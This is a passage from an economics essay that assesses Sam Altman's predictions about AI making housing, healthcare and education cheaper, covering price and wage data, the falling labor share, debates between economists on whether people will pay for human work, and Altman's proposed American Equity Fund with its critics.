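Accreditation protects existing colleges from new competitors. American students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited institutions, so a new AI college without accreditation must compete with subsidized rivals. Schools need approval too. In January 2025 Pennsylvania rejected an online charter school that planned to teach academic subjects mainly with AI software, calling the model untested. Arizona had approved a school from the same group a month earlier.

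Many students also pay for the degree itself, which employers use to sort applicants. Altman told Klein that students paying $75,000 a year to sit at home on Zoom had noticed they could watch better lectures elsewhere, though he expected the prestige of top colleges to last. Four years later he guessed that the value of a degree from a good state school would decline slightly faster than in the past decade, but would not "collapse to zero as fast as it should". Excellent AI tutoring could therefore make learning almost free while the price of a degree hardly changed.

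### A lower price or a lower bill?

Altman and Cowen disagree about whether AI will reduce healthcare spending. Altman bets that Americans will spend less, because AI will help find cures or very cheap treatments for diseases that now need expensive care for years. He also expects care to become cheaper to deliver. Cowen expects people to spend a lot more, because they will have many new treatments to buy and more years in which to buy them. In his example, people live to 98 and pay for healthcare throughout their lives.

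They could both be right about prices, since spending is price times quantity. Suppose 100 patients a year receive a $10,000 treatment, for a total of $1 million. AI cuts the price to $4,000, and 300 patients now choose it, so the total rises to $1.2 million. Researchers then use AI to develop a $50,000 treatment for a previously untreatable disease, and ten patients receive it, which adds $500,000. Total spending is now $1.7 million, up 70%, even though the price of the original treatment fell by 60%.

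The deflation thesis should be judged by the price of a given treatment or, better still, of a given improvement in health. These prices could both fall a lot even if Cowen's forecast is right. Klein said in 2021 that spending 40% of GDP on healthcare would be terrible for today's results but might be fine if everyone lived in good health to 200, and Altman agreed. A family that struggles to pay its premiums may still feel that healthcare has become more expensive, and if insurance has to cover every new treatment, the family can't choose to buy only the old ones at their new, lower prices.

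### Prices since March 2021

In the four years after Altman published the essay, the US consumer price index for shelter rose about 25% and the index for medical care rose about 10%. Average hourly pay in the private sector rose about 20%, so the time price of shelter went up about 4% and the time price of medical care fell about 8%. Published in-state tuition at public four-year colleges rose about 10% between the 2020–21 and 2024–25 school years, according to the College Board, so its time price fell too.

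The figures do not show that AI caused the falls, or that the rise in shelter counts against Altman. In March 2021 many low-paid workers were still out of work because of the pandemic, which raised average pay and makes later wage growth look smaller than it was. Many colleges had also held tuition down in the same period. The shelter index mostly tracks rents, including an estimate of what owners would pay to rent their own homes, so it is a poor guide to land prices. The government shutdown in the fall of 2025 also interrupted the collection of shelter data, and NAHB expected the resulting distortion to last through April 2026.

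Policy has also raised housing costs. American Action Forum's *Housing (Un)Affordability Is the Price of Policy Not Market Concentration* attributes much of the high price of homes to tariffs, immigration policy and local rules. NAHB's *Cost of Materials Rises, Especially for Smaller Builders* (2026) reports that builders paid 6.7% more for materials for the same house in July 2026 than a year earlier. The change Altman described has hardly begun on building sites. Potter estimates that 100 square feet of house takes about 86.5 hours of labor, compared with 85 in 1962.

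## Would people be able to afford the cheaper goods?

Even if robots halved the price of a house, the workers they replaced might not be able to afford one. Altman (2021) opened his essay by warning that power would shift further from labor to capital, and that "most people will end up worse off than they are today" unless public policy adapts.

Later in the essay, Altman wrote that people can afford a good life either by getting more money or through falling prices, and that falling prices make everyone wealthier. But falling prices make people wealthier only if their incomes fall by less than prices do.

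### Prices against pay

Suppose all prices halve and a worker's pay falls by 60%, from $50,000 to $20,000. At the new prices, $20,000 buys what $40,000 used to buy, so the worker can afford 20% less than before. A person is better off only if prices fall by a larger percentage than income.

Each household also faces its own mix of prices. If the same worker rents a home and, like the median American renter, spends 31% of income on housing, rent is $15,500, which leaves $34,500 for everything else. If rent then stays the same while other prices halve, the renter has $4,500 left after the pay cut. That buys what $9,000 used to buy, 74% less than the renter could buy before. Any pay cut of more than about 35% would leave this renter worse off.

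Debts cause a similar problem, because a $500 monthly loan payment stays at $500 when wages fall. A retired couple on a fixed pension, however, would gain from every price cut.

### The owners of what stays scarce

When a company replaces workers with cheaper machines, competition usually forces it to pass the saving on to customers. But people who own something rivals can't copy can charge more for it and keep some of the gain. The political economist Henry George made this argument about land in *Progress and Poverty* (1879).

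Suppose a worker can grow 100 bushels of wheat on a good field, or 40 on poor land that anyone may use for free. The good field's owner can charge up to 60 bushels in rent, because the worker could keep 40 by farming the poor land instead. If a new machine doubles the harvest only on the good field, the rent rises to 160 bushels and the worker still keeps 40. If it doubles both harvests, the worker keeps 80 and the owner gets 120. By the same reasoning, George concluded that if inventions removed the need for labor entirely, wages would fall to nothing and landowners would collect everything as rent.

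The economists Korinek and Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) that AI developers can earn "innovator rents", which are profits beyond what the innovation cost them. Machines that replace workers also push down wages and raise the earnings of whatever the machines need, such as land. If the machines are very profitable, investors build more of them until the profit shrinks, but the supply of land is fixed, so landowners can keep their gains.

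For the same reason, a government can tax those gains without shrinking the economy. Korinek (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, notes that taxing increases in land prices, for example, doesn't reduce the supply of land. He concludes that worker-replacing technology makes the economy larger but lowers wages, and that with enough policy tools everyone could still be better off. Where governments can't redistribute enough, he suggests changing intellectual property rules, enforcing antitrust law more strictly and investing in public projects that need many workers.

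George's extreme conclusion holds only if nothing can substitute for land. The economist Philip Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that farmers have learned to grow food on less and less land. City land is harder to replace, especially where zoning limits what people can build, so George's argument applies better to rent than to food.

### Workers' share so far

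If owners are taking more of the gains, the labor share should be falling, and in the United States it is at its lowest since records began in 1947. It was 52.8% in the latest official figures (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), down from 53.7% a quarter earlier, according to GDN Online. By a different measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of all US income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

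These figures fit Altman's warning, but they are weak evidence of AI's effect. The official labor share was about 65% in the early 1950s, as Indeed Hiring Lab notes, and its decline began decades before today's AI. Weaker unions and globalization are among the usual explanations. AI can also lower the labor share without replacing any workers, for example when a chip company makes record profits from data-center orders.

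Workers can buy more even when the labor share falls, because their total real pay is that share multiplied by real output. If the share fell from 53% to 50% while output grew by 10%, total pay would still rise by about 4%. Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the second-quarter drop to output growing faster than wages during a productivity boom.

### Would people still pay for people?

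In standard economic models, the labor share, meaning the share of national income paid to workers, falls toward zero once machines can do everything people do. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that workers would keep a substantial part of that share, because richer customers want things that come from a person. He expects workers to move into what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and live performance. Starbucks, for example, automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

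Imas relies on a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75% of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and the rest to changing prices. He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print, but 21% to the value of an AI-generated one.

In *You are not a horse*, Brian Albrecht (2026) examines where people spend the money that automation saves them. As manufactured goods got cheaper over the past century, Americans shifted their spending toward services, which pay out more of their income to workers. Albrecht argues that people would become obsolete, as horses did after the tractor, only if every product lost all its embodied labor. He cautiously calculates that if AI fully automated 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending went to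 things that were at least 30% labor, workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all income (0.15 × 0.30).

That would be less than a tenth of today's share. Output would have to grow almost 12-fold before workers' total pay got back to its present level, which would take about 26 years even at 10% growth a year. Albrecht is right that workers can gain while their share shrinks, but his minimum would keep their total pay from falling below today's level only after output had grown that much.

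He also notes that the industries that buy the most software pay 67% of their income to workers, compared with 55% in those that buy the least. But most software so far has needed skilled people to use it, so this is weak evidence about AI that can do those people's work.

Trammell begins with a model that favors labor. A person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person consumes and L the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each extra one adds less than the one before, and prices reflect what the last unit adds. With L fixed at 1, people spend 9% of their budget on human work when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, almost all spending goes to people.

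Trammell doubts this will happen, because AI will also invent new things to want. He adds a number N to the model, which rises with invention, so that machine-made goods provide utility of N(1 − e^(−K/N)). If N grows in step with K, human work's share of spending falls from 9% when both are 10 to 1% when both are 100. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because rivals kept inventing other drinks. Human services also take up the customer's time. Trammell expects that people who prefer robotaxis would turn down a human driver even if the ride were free.

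In a reply to Imas, Trammell accepts that the rich spend more on human performers than the poor do. But he points out that people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on performers. All arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP.

That figure leaves out most of the work Imas has in mind. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But hospitals hire nurses today partly because no machine can do the job, so we can't tell from the number of nurses how many patients would pay extra for a human once a machine was just as good. The art experiment comes closer to measuring this, but people may value human work differently when buying a print than when receiving intensive care.

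Trammell has the better argument about the distant future, and Imas accepts that the labor share, the share of income that goes to workers, may well fall. For the next decade or two, the history that Imas and Albrecht describe is probably a better guide, because many of the tasks that limit production will still need people. But even if the labor share stays high, most workers might not benefit. Trammell notes that a few star entertainers could receive much of it, and Imas worries about developing countries that depend on making cheap goods for rich countries.

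If Imas is right, AI also won't make everything cheap. Nurses and teachers can keep their incomes only if customers keep paying for their services, so those services can't become nearly free.

### The American Equity Fund

Altman proposed making every citizen an owner through an American Equity Fund. The fund would take 2.5% of the market value of large companies each year, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, paid in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal part of both. Altman cited George in support of the land tax, arguing that land becomes valuable mainly because of what other people build and do around it.

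Altman projected that after a decade, 250 million adults would each receive about $13,500 a year. He started with $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double, and subtracted 15% because the tax would lower their prices. A 2.5% tax on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 per adult. The arithmetic is correct, but the total includes companies too small to be taxed. Altman also proposed delaying the full tax rates until GDP had grown by 50%, which he noted had last taken 13 years. Paying the full amount after a decade would therefore require faster growth, although he said people would get $13,500 even if AI didn't speed growth up.

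With such a payment, the worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $20,000 would have $33,500. If all prices halved, that would buy a third more than the old salary did. If rent stayed at $15,500 while other prices halved, the worker could buy only 4% more of everything else, and a 5% rent increase would wipe out that gain. Altman made a similar point when he wrote that redistribution alone won't work if housing, healthcare and education keep getting more expensive.

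William Gale of the Brookings Institution is one of the few economists who have answered the essay directly. In GovAI's seminar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he said he loved the idea of making everybody an owner, but he worried about administration and tax avoidance. If the government taxed only companies and land, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Avoidance is less of a problem when the company itself pays the tax, because whoever buys the shares still bears it. Altman had already raised a problem he considered larger, that companies might pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. He told the seminar that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad" and that people should take the technological ones more seriously.

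### Who would pass the tax?

Ezra Klein's main objection, in *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, was political. He told Altman that "policy reflects power" rather than preceding it. If AI makes the owners of companies and land much more powerful, Congress would have to impose a large new tax on them just when they were best able to stop it.

Altman replied that giving people shares rather than cash would transfer some power over time. Klein answered that power would have to shift before the policy could pass, and Altman conceded that if his thinking had a "big bug", this was probably it.

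The transfer would also be slow. If a company issued new shares worth 2.5% of its value every year, its original owners would still hold about 78% after ten years and 60% after twenty. Roughly $8,500 of the projected $13,600 would arrive as shares. People who had lost most of their pay would most need the say in the economy that shares provide, but they would have to sell the shares to buy groceries.

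Klein thought the political arrangements had to be in place before the technology arrived. Altman offered OpenAI as a model, because it had capped its investors' returns in advance and decided where the rest would go. But OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025, which suggests that such promises are hard to keep once a company becomes valuable. In 2026 the company proposed a national public wealth fund that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens. AI companies would provide part of the starting money (Fortune, 2026), which is a much vaguer commitment than the 2.5% annual tax Altman had proposed.

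Some critics think such plans are a mistake even if they could pass. Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low rates and broad tax bases. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), they respond to newer proposals rather than the 2021 fund. They argue that predictions about AI and jobs are still speculation, and that governments should avoid taxes that penalize investment. They say workers and owners have received roughly stable shares of net national income over the last century. Net income excludes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which is one reason the labor share looks more stable in their figures than in the official ones.

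They also oppose a special fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. A similar US program for workers hurt by foreign trade reached few of them, partly because it is hard to prove why someone was laid off. Altman's fund would avoid this problem by paying everyone.

Their point about investment is a stronger objection to Altman's company tax. If shares return 7% a year, a tax of 2.5% of their value takes more than a third of the return, and investors might build fewer of the robots and factories that are supposed to make goods cheap. The land tax doesn't have this drawback, but it would supply less than 40% of the fund's money.
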